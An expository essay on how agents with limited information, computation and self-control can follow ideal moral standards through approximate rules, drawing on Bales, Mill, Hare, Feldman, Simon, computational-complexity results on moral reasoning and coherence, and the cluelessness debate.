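# How limited agents follow ideal ethical principles by approximation and monitoring

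## Ideal standards, decision procedures and limited agents

Moral philosophers and decision theorists often describe what an agent ought to do as though the agent knew everything relevant and had unlimited time to think. Real agents are bounded, meaning that they have limited information, time, memory, computing power and self-control. A bounded agent may accept a clear moral principle and still be unable to apply it in most cases. The usual advice is to follow simpler rules that approximate what the principle requires, and to monitor whether they still do. Philosophers disagree about how to choose those rules and when to set them aside, and some doubt that a principle nobody can use should be kept as a standard at all.

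Suppose a man is drowning, and a passer-by believes that one should always do whatever has the best consequences. She could list her options, estimate how each would affect everyone involved, and compare the totals. But the man would drown while she did this, so by her own principle it would be wrong to apply the principle this way. Bales (1973), in *Czego należy oczekiwać od utylitaryzmu czynów?*, pointed out that sitting down to compare the merits of helping and not helping amounts to choosing not to help. Similarly, someone who stops to weigh up a promise due in the next minute ends up not keeping it.

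### Criterion and procedure

The passer-by's principle is act consequentialism, the view that an act is right if no available act has better consequences. (Act utilitarianism is the version that counts only well-being as good.) Act consequentialism is a criterion of rightness, an account of what makes an act right, whether or not anyone can tell. Her listing and comparing is a decision procedure, the method an agent uses to choose. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, argued that a family of objections to the theory came from confusing the two.

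The objections take several forms, which he set out again in the 1973 paper. The mild objection is that estimating consequences is slow and often impracticable. A harsher one is that it never ends, because calculating is itself an act, so a consistent utilitarian must first calculate whether to calculate, then whether to do *that*, and so on. Bales allowed that these arguments might well succeed against the procedure, but they leave the criterion unaffected. Logically, a utilitarian could choose by drawing lots, following rules without exception or reading a horoscope. The case against the horoscope rests on evidence that people who rely on it do badly by the criterion.

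The criterion is useful even to people who never consult it at the moment of choice. It determines what they should look for and gives them a standard for comparing rules. Bales compared it to physics. Newton's laws help us deal with the world, even though someone trapped in a burning building would die in the flames if he stopped to work out whether a jump from the first floor would kill him.

John Stuart Mill answered the same complaint a century earlier in *What Utilitarianism Is*, the second chapter of his *Utilitarianism* (1861). His critics said there is no time before acting to calculate an action's effects on the general happiness. He replied that one might as well say nobody can live by Christianity because there is no time to read both Testaments before every act. He also pointed out that sailors, who navigate by the tables of star positions in the Nautical Almanac, "go to sea with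 it ready calculated". The comparison makes ethics look somewhat more exact than it is. Astronomers compiled the almanac from a theory they could actually apply, and navigators could check the results against the sky, whereas Mill's rules come from long experience of how kinds of action tend to turn out, and nobody has derived them in full from the principle of utility. Ethics does share with navigation the division between a slow stage of working things out and a fast stage of using the results.

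Henry Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* that the end that supplies the criterion need not be the end at which a person consciously aims. If people produce more happiness when they often act from motives other than general benevolence, a utilitarian has reason to prefer those motives. Choosing a decision procedure therefore requires both a criterion and facts about the agent, such as how much she knows, how fast she thinks and what tempts her. The best procedure may differ from person to person under the same criterion.

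### Three limits

Even act consequentialists seldom recommend calculating the consequences of every choice. Brad Hooker lists their reasons in *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism*. Most of these reasons involve limited information, limited computation, or bias and weak self-control, and each of these problems calls for a different remedy.

The first limit on agents is missing information. Lars Bergström (1996), in *Reflections on Consequentialism*, imagines a man deciding whether to spend his money on a film or on a lottery ticket whose winnings he would give to Oxfam. Ten thousand tickets are unsold, buyers may ask for any number, and number 4711 will win a million dollars. Buying that ticket would have far better consequences than going to the cinema, but he cannot discover this by thinking, however hard he tries. Sometimes the missing fact is about value. In Hooker's example, Jack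 and Jill can predict that a holiday together will make them fall in love and that coming home will end it, but they may still not know whether the whole episode would be worth having.

An agent can also have all the facts it needs but be unable to process them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* reports an argument by the philosopher John Pollock about planning a week. Someone who makes 300 decisions that week, with only two options each time, has 2^300 possible plans, or roughly 10^90, which is more than the estimated number of elementary particles in the universe. Nobody can compare them all to find the best. Computer scientists have proved, on standard assumptions, that many problems of this general kind have no fast exact method. Extra thinking does help here, unlike in the lottery, but the opportunity may pass while the agent thinks.

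When people are biased, thinking more can make their judgments worse. Hooker remarks that most people believe the political party that would benefit them most would also be best for the country, which is a bad sign for attempts at impartial calculation. R. M. Hare (1978), in *Moral Conflicts*, called this fault "cooking". Someone in trouble easily persuades himself that a lie will do him a lot of good and others little harm, when an impartial look would show that the indirect harms far outweigh the gains.

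An agent that lacks information can investigate, or choose an option that does tolerably well however the facts turn out. An agent that can't compute enough when it has to decide can work things out in advance, as with the almanac. To guard against bias, an agent needs a rule that it follows even when there is plenty of time and the argument for breaking it looks good. A rule adopted to save time gives no such reason to follow it when there is time to spare. This is why Hare disliked the phrase "rule of thumb" for moral rules. An engineer who departs from a rule of thumb feels no compunction, but a well-brought-up person who breaks a promise feels some, even when she is sure that she ought to break it. Hare thought she would be a worse person if she did not.

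Trust is another reason for firm rules, and would be even if everybody were honest. People need assurance that others will not attack them, rob them or break promises to them. Hooker observes that a neighbour who decides case by case whether keeping his word is for the best gives less of that assurance than one who simply keeps it.

### Hare's archangel and prole

Hare built these considerations into a two-level account of moral thinking. In his example, a father has promised his children a picnic on the river when a lifelong friend arrives from Australia, in Oxford for one afternoon, and wants to see the colleges. The father has learnt two principles, to keep his promises and not to disappoint his friends, and he now cannot follow both. Both principles belong to the intuitive level. They are simple enough to learn, general enough to cover many situations, and backed by feeling. They were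 not designed to settle conflicts between them, and the father cannot settle this one by consulting his upbringing again.

At the critical level, the father looks for a judgement about this exact situation that he could accept whichever position he occupied in it, whether his own, a child's or the friend's. Hare argued that anyone who does this fully will reach the same judgement as an act utilitarian, because no other judgement will do the best, all in all, for everyone concerned. Critical principles can be as specific as one likes, but intuitive principles have to be fairly general to be useful, so sooner or later they will handle a case wrongly.

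Hare describes two imaginary figures at opposite extremes. The archangel has "superhuman powers of thought, superhuman knowledge, and no human weaknesses". He takes in a new situation at once, with the consequences of every alternative, and sees what to do, so he needs no rules, good habits or intuitions. The prole, named after the lower class in Orwell's *1984*, is incapable of critical thinking even when he has leisure for it, and must get his principles from other people by education or imitation. The archangel lacks exactly the three limits described above and has no need for approximate rules, which suggests that agents need such rules because of their limits and not because of anything in the ideal itself.

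Real people fall somewhere between Hare's archangel and his prole, and their position can shift. Hare thought that when to think like each depends on one's own powers and has no general philosophical answer, and he warned that people who overrate themselves end up as fallen archangels. He did regard the relation between the two levels of thinking as a philosophical matter. On his account, the right act is whatever the archangel would pronounce right. Intuitive thinking gives the rest of us "a working approximation to this", and critical thinking selects the principles that make the approximation a good one.

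Late in the lecture, Hare adds that this approach is not limited to utilitarians. A Kantian, who judges conduct by whether its maxim could hold for everyone, can adopt a set of maxims whose acceptance leads to the acts an archangel would choose by applying the categorical imperative directly on each occasion. Fred Feldman (2012), in *True and Useful*, calls the same difficulty the implementability problem: people with normal abilities lack the information they would need to apply act utilitarianism, or other theories in normative ethics, directly. Richard Chappell (2012), in *Assessing Decision Procedures*, takes Feldman to mean that the problem arises for any theory on which the rightness of an act depends on features the agent may not know about. Nearly every theory that anyone holds is of this kind. W. D. Ross, who thought that duties of promise-keeping and gratitude do not reduce to good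 consequences, conceded that there is much truth in calling the right act a "fortunate act".

Kantians can adopt the structure more easily than the measurement, though. A utilitarian can add up the good lost when a rule misfires and compare it with the good lost under another rule. But a Kantian who thinks that certain acts are never permissible has no obvious way to judge whether a set of maxims with a few grave violations is closer to the ideal than one with many slight violations, and Hare does not explain how to make that comparison.

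### Should the standard come down?

Some philosophers draw a more drastic conclusion from human limits. If nobody can apply the ideal standard, perhaps it is not the right standard for us. The argument runs:

1. If an agent ought to do something, the agent can do it.
2. Bounded agents cannot apply the ideal standard.
3. So the ideal standard is not what bounded agents ought to follow.

The usual support for the first premise is a case of physical inability. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a ten-ton truck has pinned Abe to the ground, and Beth, a bystander, cannot lift it. It seems wrong to say that she ought to lift the truck, though she ought to telephone for help or comfort him. Nearly everyone accepts these judgments about this case.

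But the lottery case differs from the truck case, because the man outside the cinema can walk in and buy ticket 4711. He just can't find out that it is the ticket to ask for. The second premise concerns an inability to *identify* the best act, while the first, on its ordinary reading, concerns an inability to *perform* it, so the conclusion does not follow. Bergström sees this and strengthens the first premise to say that an act is obligatory only if it has some property that makes it obligatory and the agent can know, or have good reason to believe, that it has that property. He finds this just as plausible as the familiar slogan, because moral norms exist to guide action and "buy the winning ticket" guides nobody. If he is right, the criterion that judges acts by their actual consequences is false.

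The strengthened premise is somewhat persuasive, but the truck example does not support it, and Bergström himself gives a reason to doubt it. He writes in a footnote that when he wants to know what he ought to do, he wants to know this for the situation as it actually is, not merely in light of what he has good reason to believe. That is a strange thing to want if the facts he cannot find out have no bearing on the answer. It is also hard to see why anyone would go to the trouble of getting more information before a decision if the existing evidence already determined everything that mattered.

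Outside ethics, even theplain claim that "ought" implies "can" is disputed. Richard Feldman (not Fred Feldman, who proposed the two-level theory) and Earl Conee argued in 1985 that a person's evidence can support a belief she is unable to form. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy expands their example to a mother who cannot bring herself to assess the evidence of her son's guilt, even though that evidence justifies believing him guilty. The encyclopedia is rightly cautious about extending this result to morality, since a standard can grade beliefs without demanding anything of anyone. Yet a criterion of rightness, as Bales understood it, grades acts in much the same way.

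The second premise is true if "apply" means working out, at the moment of choice, which option is best in every case. It is much less clearly true if "apply" means something weaker. People can sometimes see that an act would be terrible, as Bergström agrees, and they can compare two policies when they have time, even if they could not compare two thousand acts in a hurry. He would reply that this helps little, because such terrible cases are rare in ordinary life and, in his view, we have no reason to believe that our everyday rules usually pick out the acts with the best consequences. This is the most serious objection to approximation, because claiming that a rule comes close to the ideal requires some evidence of how close it is.

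The conclusion has two meanings. If "follow" means "use as a decision procedure", then Mill, Bales and Hare all accept it without having to change their theories. If it means "be judged by", the argument does not support the conclusion without Bergström's extra principle. Human limits are a good reason to change the procedure, but changing the standard needs a further argument about what standards are for.

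### Keeping, replacing or combining

The first response is to keep the ideal standard and approximate it. Hare takes this approach, as does Peter Railton in his 1984 article "Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality". Railton distinguishes objective consequentialism, which is a criterion for acts, from subjective consequentialism, which tells people to deliberate about consequences at every choice. Once the criterion is fixed, he wrote, the choice between modes of decision-making becomes an empirical question. His own model agent usually acts from affection and habit, but would change those habits if they stopped serving the good. Defenders of idealisation often cite introductory physics, where students learn about motion without friction before adding friction back. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this comparison is imperfect, because physicists treat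 the version with friction as an improvement, while many philosophers treat the ideal agent as the final account.

This response requires a measure of how closely a rule approximates the ideal. Regret, the value lost by following the approximation instead of the ideal, is a better measure than the number of right acts. Bales suggested that a rule succeeds if its acceptance increases that number. But there is nearly always a winning lottery ticket that the person could have bought, so nearly every act is less than the best, and good and bad rules alike would score close to zero. Regret distinguishes a person who misses a lottery win from one who lets a man drown, although both fail to do the best thing available.

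The second response is to replace the ideal with a standard made for bounded agents, such as *satisficing*, which the economist Herbert Simon proposed in the 1950s. Someone looking for a flat could in theory list every flat on the market, score each one for cost, size and quiet, estimate the chance of getting it and choose the highest weighted total. A satisficer instead decides beforehand what would be good enough and takes the first flat that qualifies. On a common reading, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows, Simon meant satisficing as the standard of rational choice for agents like us, not as second best, so someone who fails to optimise has made no mistake.

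The result of satisficing then depends on the threshold. If it is too low, the searcher buys the first car on the lot. Setting it well requires some idea of what other options exist and how long they would take to find, which critics suspect is as hard as the optimising that satisficing was supposed to avoid. Satisficing is less plausible as a moral standard. Hooker, adapting a case of Tim Mulgan's, imagines a person who can press one button to save fifty people from terrible pain or another to save forty-nine, with no sacrifice either way. If saving forty-nine is good enough, pressing the second button is permissible, which hardly anyone can believe. This is not an objection to satisficing as a decision procedure, because Simon's reason for stopping early was the effort of searching further, and here the person already knows both options. But it suggests that settling for "good enough" is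 justified by the effort or sacrifice that doing better would require, and that when doing better requires neither, the standard of choosing the best option applies again.

Christopher Cherniak's *Minimal Rationality* (1986) takes a similar approach to belief. Logicians' ideal agents hold no inconsistent beliefs. Testing 140 logically independent beliefs for consistency by brute force would mean checking 2^140 combinations of true and false, about 1.4 × 10^42, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy estimates would take a very fast supercomputer 20 billion years. (The encyclopedia describes these as pairs of beliefs, but the number is the count of lines in the truth table.) Cherniak required only that a minimally rational agent sometimes eliminate some of the inconsistencies that arise. Kwame Anthony Appiah worried that this is too little to characterise an agent at all, and someone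 who removed a few contradictions and ignored the rest would indeed qualify. Cherniak's answer was a theory of feasible inferences, which draws on the facts of human memory and sets a higher standard where the relevant information is easily available to the agent. His replacement for the ideal therefore also needs approximate rules. An agent needs to know which contradictions are worth looking for, just as Simon's searcher needs to know what to require of a flat, and neither can be worked out from the fact of being limited alone.

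A third group combines the two. Feldman's theory has a theoretical level and a practical level. The theoretical level states the conditions for an act to be objectively obligatory and is meant to be true. The practical level is meant to be usable by someone who lacks the information needed to apply the theoretical one. Feldman sets conditions for a practical principle to be a good match for a theoretical one, including that it should actually help. He thinks the popular advice to maximise expected utility (the average value of an act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) fails this condition. It is hard to know which act will turn out best, and harder still to know which has the highest expected utility, because that requires a probability and a value for every outcome of every option.

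A medical case from Frank Jackson shows how far a good decision procedure can depart from the ideal standard. Dr Jill can give her patient drug A, which will relieve the illness without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but she cannot tell which is which. She should give A, even though she knows it is not the best act available. If she tossed a coin between B and C, she would match the archangel's choice half the time and kill her patient the other half, whereas giving A never matches that choice but keeps her patients alive. Hare's formula, that the best principles are those which yield actions "most approximating" to the archangel's, therefore needs careful handling, because it favours the coin if approximation is measured by how often the acts agree, and drug A if it is measured by how little value is lost.

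Holly Smith's book *Making Morality Work* (2018) defends a similar hybrid. It places a ranked series of decision guides below a criterion of rightness, and an agent uses the highest-ranked guide she can apply. In an earlier paper, "Subjective Rightness" (2010), Smith looked for guides with very good success rates but, as Feldman notes, did not insist on perfect ones.

In *Action Guidance and Rational Decision Procedures* (2012), Chappell objects to Smith and Feldman that the series should not extend down to instructions that even the most confused agent can follow. Incompetent agents act badly, so instructions fitted to their abilities would have to tell them to act badly. When Feldman's imaginary moral guide meets a reckless person, he doesn't comment on the recklessness and bases his advice on the views the person already has. Chappell thinks the guide should tell him to revise those views.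 In his view, what matters is what it would be reasonable to do on the evidence, and if some people cannot respond to evidence, that is not a flaw in the theory. This seems right about recklessness, since a person can drop a foolish attitude to risk on being shown that it is foolish. It is less obviously right about slowness, because nobody can decide to have a better memory, and a guide that ignores this is no use to someone with a poor one.

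The rules in a combined theory must therefore be ones the agent can use, and little must be lost by using them. Improving a rule in one of these respects often makes it worse in the other. Smith's ranking reduces this conflict by offering several rules instead of one, but the agent must then judge correctly which of them she can apply. The people most likely to choose a rule beyond their abilities are those Hare meant by "fallen archangels".

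## Why the ideal often cannot be computed or known

Whether an agent can use a moral guide depends on how much work the guide takes to apply, which computer scientists can measure. Their results show that applying many moral ideals would take more calculation than any agent could do in time. Other ideals require facts that no calculation would supply.

### How the work grows

*On the computational complexity of ethics* (Stenseke, 2024) uses a salad bar to introduce how computational complexity is measured. A diner who judges each ingredient separately makes one judgment per ingredient, so doubling the number of ingredients doubles the time she needs. But she may love pineapple and sun-dried tomatoes separately and loathe them together, so to be sure of finding the best salad she has to judge every combination. With n ingredients there are 2^n − 1 combinations, because each ingredient is either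 in or out and an empty bowl does not count. Thirty ingredients give 1,073,741,823 salads, which would take her 34 years to judge at one a second. The same problem arises in moral choices whenever acts affect each other's value, as when a relief agency can open a clinic, repair the only road to it, or do both.

Each extra ingredient doubles the work, so a machine a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more. A machine that checks a billion salads a second would need 13 days for 50 ingredients and about 37 years for 60. (Stenseke prints 37 billion years, which is too long by a factor of a billion.)

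For this reason computer scientists classify problems by how the number of steps needed to solve them grows with the size of the input, n, rather than by time in seconds. If a method's step count never exceeds some fixed power of n, such as n², the method runs in polynomial time, and they call the problem tractable. The quantity 2^n eventually outgrows every such power. They usually count steps for the worst case, the input of a given size that takes the method longest, because that count is an upper limit for every input of that size.

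A problem can have a huge number of possible solutions and still be easy to solve. A city has an astronomical number of routes between two addresses, but a phone can find the shortest almost at once because every stretch of the shortest route is itself the shortest way between its two ends. Proving that a problem is hard requires showing that no fast method exists, and for most problems nobody knows how to do this outright.

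Computer scientists compare problems with one another instead. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which anyone can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. One example is whether forty volunteers can fill every shift without breaking any of their conditions. Finding a suitable rota may take a very long time, but checking a finished one is quick. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. To prove that a problem is NP-hard, one shows how to quickly rewrite any case of a known NP-hard problem as a case of the new one. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem. Most researchers believe that none exists, which is equivalent to saying that P (the problems solvable in polynomial time) does not equal NP. The question was still open in late November 2026.

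### Three moral theories as computing problems

Stenseke takes tasks that each of three moral theories sets, writes them down as an input and a required output, and asks how fast a computer could produce the exact answer. His consequentialist agent starts with a large advantage. It can consult an oracle that gives the value of the outcome of any act or plan in one step. Choosing the best of n single acts then takes n questions. The number rises steeply once the agent can do several things:

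| Available acts | Plans of one or two acts | Plans of any length, order ignored | Plans of any length, order counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 55 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 30 | 465 | 1,073,741,823 | about 7 × 10^32 |

Order matters because a doctor who tests and then treats may get a different result from one who treats and then tests.

These counts do not depend on whether P equals NP. If the oracle's answers follow no pattern, an agent must examine every plan to know which is best. But moral value usually follows patterns. Most of the acts a person could choose on a given day hardly affect each other's value, so an agent that knows which ones do can skip most of the questions to the oracle.

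Real agents have no oracle to tell them what their acts will cause, so they must estimate it. Stenseke models this with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each variable has a table of probabilities given its immediate causes. His example has eight variables, including whether it is a public holiday, whether the train operators are stressed, whether a trolley has run away and whether someone pulls the lever. The agent has to estimate how likely the trolley is to hit five people.

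Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that calculating such probabilities exactly is NP-hard in general. His proof uses the network to represent a standard NP-hard problem, deciding whether any combination of true and false values for a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. In the network, a fair coin sets each variable, and a final variable is true exactly when the formula is. The probability that the final variable is true is above zero only if some combination works, so anyone who could calculate that probability could solve the original problem.

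Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that approximate inference is NP-hard too, for instance when a doctor reasons from symptoms back to their cause. Predicting forwards from known causes is easier. Simulating the network a few thousand times and counting how often an outcome occurs usually gives its probability to within a percentage point or two. But this is of little use for rare disasters, since a one-in-a-million event will probably not occur in any of the runs.

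Planning is even harder when the world changes as the agent acts and the agent sees only part of it. If there is no limit on how far ahead the plan must look, no algorithm can find the best policy in every case. Stenseke gives the example of a kindergarten manager who has fewer babysitters than children and loses track of any child that nobody is watching. In the general version of her problem, even finding an allocation of babysitters that is guaranteed to approximate the best one is intractable.

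Applying rules can take less computation than weighing consequences. A machine that had stored the right response to every situation could answer in a single step. Felix Lindner and colleagues found in 2020 that the time needed to check a plan against deontological prohibitions grows only in proportion to the plan's size, while the utilitarian check belongs to a class of problems thought to be harder than those in NP. But someone has to supply the right responses, and the machine has to recognise which situation it is in. For a self-driving car, "do not harm others" translates fairly well into "do not hit anyone", but a robot in a classroom could cause harm in indefinitely many ways.

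In Stenseke's treatment of the Golden Rule, the difficulty again shifts from calculation to knowledge. An agent that consults only its own preferences needs one check for each pairing of an act with a preference. But this version of the rule would forbid a judge to send anyone to prison, because he would not like to go there himself. If the agent consults other people's preferences, the number of checks is multiplied by the number of people. With 20 acts and 1,000 people who have 10 preferences each, that makes 200,000 checks, which a computer can finish in well under a second. But someone would first have to find out how each act affects each preference, which means gathering 200,000 facts.

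Stenseke treats virtue ethics as a problem of learning. Suppose a learner sees acts that a wise person has labelled courageous or not, and has to choose among a finite set of possible definitions of courage. If the right definition is in the set, a standard theorem says how many randomly chosen examples are enough:

n = (1/ε) × ln(|H|/δ)

Here |H| is the number of definitions, ε is the share of new cases the learner may get wrong, and δ is the chance of doing worse than that. With a million definitions and 5% for both ε and δ, 337 examples are enough. But finding a definition that fits the examples can be NP-hard, even when the definitions have a fairly simple form. The guarantee also assumes that new cases come from the same source as the old ones. Finally, whoever draws up the set of definitions has already made a moral judgment about which features of an act could matter, and the learner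 accepts it without checking.

Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. The results support this if "perfect" means that one fast procedure returns the exact answer to every case of these general problems, and if P does not equal NP. He assumes that moral problems come with definite goals and numerical values. He argues that real problems contain at least as much information as his simplified ones, so the simplified ones give a lower bound on difficulty. That defence is weak, because extra information can make a problem easier. A map that shows where a destination lies contains more information than a list of junctions and distances, but it lets a traveller ignore most of the roads. Stenseke also concentrates on exact answers because, as he rightly says, anyone who accepts an approximation must first say how close is close enough. But bounded agents need an answer to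 that question more than to any other.

He then proposes that a theory meant to guide action should only set problems that its followers can solve. This is a sensible demand on a decision procedure, but a criterion of rightness, as Bales understood it, need not meet that demand.

### Making moral judgments cohere

Researchers have worked out, for one moral task, both how hard the ideal is to compute and how close a fast method can come to it. John Rawls held that people justify ethical principles by adjusting them and their judgments about particular cases until the two fit together. *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction* (Thagard and Verbeurgt, 1997) defines this kind of fit precisely and also applies the definition to law, perception and scientific explanation. The task is to accept or reject each element in a set, given constraints between pairs of elements. A positive constraint links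 elements that support each other, and is satisfied if both are accepted or both rejected. A negative constraint links elements that conflict, and is satisfied if exactly one is accepted. Each constraint has a weight, and the most coherent division into accepted and rejected elements is the one that satisfies the greatest total weight.

Consider four judgments:

- A: Lying is always wrong.
- B: A doctor should not lie to a patient about a diagnosis.
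- C: It is right to lie to a murderer about where his victim is hiding.
- D: Lying is wrong only when it does more harm than good.

Suppose A supports B (weight 3) and conflicts with C (4) and D (2), while D supports C (3) and B (1). No way of dividing them into accepted and rejected satisfies every constraint, because B should be grouped with both A and D, but A and D should be separated. Accepting C and D and rejecting A and B scores 12 out of 13. The opposite moral outlook, which accepts A and B and rejects C and D, also scores 12.

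The tie arises because constraints concern only whether two judgments get the same treatment, so swapping the accepted and rejected sets never changes the score. Blokpoel and van Rooij (2025), in *Chapter 6 - Coherence*, remark that on this model someone who reversed every belief would be exactly as coherent as before. Thagard and Verbeurgt address this by giving some elements, such as reports of observations, a degree of acceptability of their own. In ethics, the obvious candidates are firm judgments about cases. If B and C each add 3 points when accepted, the best division accepts B, C and D and rejects A, for a score of 16.

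Four judgments allow only 16 divisions, few enough to check by hand, but fifty allow about 10^15 and a hundred about 1.27 × 10^30. Thagard and Verbeurgt used a known problem called Max-Cut to show that a general shortcut is unlikely. Suppose a host wants to split quarrelling guests between two rooms, and each quarrel has a weight. Max-Cut is the problem of finding the split that puts the greatest total weight of quarrels between guests in different rooms. If the guests are judgments, the quarrels are negative constraints, and there are no positive constraints, then the most coherent division is the maximum cut. A fast method for coherence would therefore solve Max-Cut, which is NP-hard, so coherence is NP-hard as well.

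It is much easier to discover that a set of judgments contains a conflict. One can accept a single judgment and follow the constraints outwards, giving each neighbouring judgment the verdict its constraint requires. If no judgment receives two different verdicts, the set is consistent. *Global Coherence* (2026), which studies consistency in teams of AI agents, draws the same contrast between finding a conflict, which takes little computation, and finding the smallest repair, which is as hard as Max-Cut.

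### How close a fast method can come

Tossing a coin for each judgment satisfies half the weight of the constraints on average. Thagard and Verbeurgt discuss several faster alternatives to exhaustive search, including a neural network and a greedy method that makes whichever choice looks best at the time. The one with a strong guarantee uses semidefinite programming, a technique that Michel Goemans and David Williamson applied to Max-Cut in 1995. It works in three steps:

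1. Represent each judgment by an arrow of length one, free to point in any direction in a space with as many dimensions as there are judgments.
2. Choose the directions so that, as far as possible, positively linked arrows point the same way and negatively linked arrows point opposite ways. If θ is the angle between two arrows, a negative constraint scores its weight times (1 − cos θ)/2, and a positive one its weight times (1 + cos θ)/2.
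3. Slice the space in two with a random flat cut through the origin. Accept the judgments whose arrows fall on one side and reject the rest.

The second step takes only polynomial time, because the arrows' directions can vary continuously, while a verdict can take only two values. The cut separates two arrows at an angle θ with probability θ/π. For a negative constraint, the ratio of this probability to the arrows' score, (1 − cos θ)/2, never falls below about 0.878, which it reaches near 134 degrees. Positive constraints have the same minimum ratio. The best arrows score at least as well as the best verdicts, because arrows that all point along a single line can represent any set of verdicts. The final division therefore satisfies, on average, at least 0.878 of the weight that the best division would.

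For three decades nobody knew whether a better method could guarantee more. Johan Håstad had shown that guaranteeing more than 16/17, or about 0.941, was NP-hard, which left the range between 0.878 and 0.941 open. The answer came to depend on the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes it, roughly, as the claim that satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard even when a poor approximation is acceptable. In a unique game, each constraint links two variables so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. Khot conjectured that, when the variables can take enough different values, it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which nearly all the constraints can be satisfied at once from games in which hardly any can. He and three colleagues later showed that, if the conjecture is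 true, guaranteeing any more than 0.878 on Max-Cut is NP-hard.

OpenAI published an AI-generated proof of the conjecture in October 2026. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the proof comes with a certificate for the proof checker Lean, and that OpenAI also released a direct proof for Max-Cut that does not use the conjecture. Because Max-Cut is a special case of coherence, its limit also applies to coherence. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee more than about 0.878 of the greatest possible coherence.

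A division can meet the guaranteed score and still get most of the verdicts wrong. In the example about lying, accepting only A and B scores 15 out of 16, or 94%, which is above 0.878. But it differs from the best division on three of the four judgments, including whether to lie to the murderer. Blokpoel and van Rooij state the general result that a nearly maximal division can differ from the maximal one as much as one likes, and that no polynomial-time method can guarantee getting all but a fixed number of verdicts right unless P equals NP. People act on verdicts, so in ethics these errors matter more than losing up to 12% of the score. How much regret they cause depends on the stakes of the resulting acts, which the constraint weights do not measure.

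In *The Incoherence of Heuristically Explaining Coherence*, Wright objects both to the model and to the reply that people get around its computational hardness by using shortcuts. If people use a shortcut, they are not maximising coherence, and a theory on which they do maximise it is a wrong description of them. This is a real difficulty for psychology but less of one for ethics, where maximal coherence can serve as the ideal standard and the shortcut as the decision procedure.

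### Where hard problems become easy

NP-hardness is a property of a class of problems with inputs of unlimited size, so no single moral decision is NP-hard, and a small one may be easy to solve exactly. *Benchmarking graph construction by large language models for coherence-driven inference* (2025) reduces coherence to Max-Cut and finds exact solutions feasible at every size it considers. The main difficulty in that work is getting a language model to extract the right constraints from a text. *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments* (2025) also reports exact solutions at useful scales.

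Large problems can be easy too, if their parts are only loosely connected. Treewidth measures this connectedness, and is roughly the number of elements one has to consider together when solving the problem piece by piece. *Global Coherence* estimates that exact checking takes about n × d^(w+1) steps, for n variables with d possible values each and treewidth w. By this formula, fifty accept-or-reject judgments with treewidth 3 need about 800 steps, compared with 10^15 for exhaustive search. If each variable has a thousand possible values, a chain of a hundred variables (treewidth 1) needs about 10^8 steps, but five variables that all constrain one another (treewidth 4) need about 5 × 10^15.

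Probabilistic inference is also easier in some cases. In a simple chain of causes, each affecting only the next, an agent can eliminate the variables one at a time, and the work grows only in proportion to the chain's length. Approximate inference is tractable in networks with no probabilities very close to zero. Computer scientists call a problem fixed-parameter tractable when the explosive growth in computation comes from one feature of the input, such as treewidth, and the problem remains manageable as long as that feature is small.

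Everyday moral problems may be mostly easy, but a worst-case theorem does not show how common the hard cases are. People can also create hard cases deliberately. For example, a negotiator who wants to hide a bad term can write a contract in which every clause depends on several others. Stenseke warns that the restrictions that make a model tractable are not guaranteed to hold in the world. Someone who deletes causal links until the calculation is manageable may get an exact answer about a situation that differs from her own. An agent that cannot examine everything must also decide whether to look at many options briefly or a few in depth, and when to stop.

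### Consequences that nobody can foresee

Even if these calculations took no time, a consequentialist would not know which acts have the best consequences, because most consequences lie in a future about which she has almost no evidence. James Lenman makes this point in "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000) with the example of a bandit who spares a pregnant woman during a raid in what is now southern Germany, around 100 BC. The woman is an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Judged by its actual consequences, sparing her may well have been wrong, but the bandit could not have found that out.

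The case is less unusual than it looks. Which child a couple conceives depends on exactly when they conceive, so an act that delays someone by a minute can change who is born. Those people then affect when others conceive, and after some centuries much of the population may be different people. Killing people, saving lives and having children directly affect who exists later, but holding up traffic can affect it too. Lenman concludes that the consequences we can foresee are a tiny part of the total, and that we have no idea whether the rest favour one act or the other.

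The usual reply is that unknown effects cancel in expectation. Hilary Greaves defends a version of it in "Cluelessness" (2016). Helping an old lady across the road might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but not helping her is just as likely to. Every such story about one act has an equally likely counterpart about the other, so the unforeseeable effects add nothing to the difference in expected value, and the foreseeable benefit to the old lady makes helping the better choice.

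Suppose the foreseeable advantage of helping is 1 unit, and the unforeseeable difference follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1,000 units. Helping then has about a 50.04% chance of having the better actual consequences, but its expected advantage is still 1 unit. So Lenman is right that we can hardly ever tell which act is objectively best, but we may still have a reason to prefer one, as Greaves argues.

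Lenman anticipated the reply and raised two objections. One is that it relies on a principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities where evidence is lacking and gives inconsistent answers depending on how we divide the possibilities. Suppose we know only that a cube's side is between 0 and 2 metres. Indifference about its length makes a side under 1 metre 50% likely, but indifference about its volume makes it 12.5% likely. Greaves answers that her argument needs only a symmetry between two acts and doesn't divide a range in this way, which seems convincing in the case of the old lady.

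His other objection is that the remaining reason is absurdly weak. He compares acting on it to choosing between two plans for a huge military landing because one of them will leave a dog with a broken leg, while knowing nothing about which plan would kill more people. The comparison is somewhat persuasive, because resting so large a choice on so little is uncomfortable. But if the evidence really is balanced, nothing outweighs the dog's leg, and the large unknowns on both sides don't make it a weaker reason.

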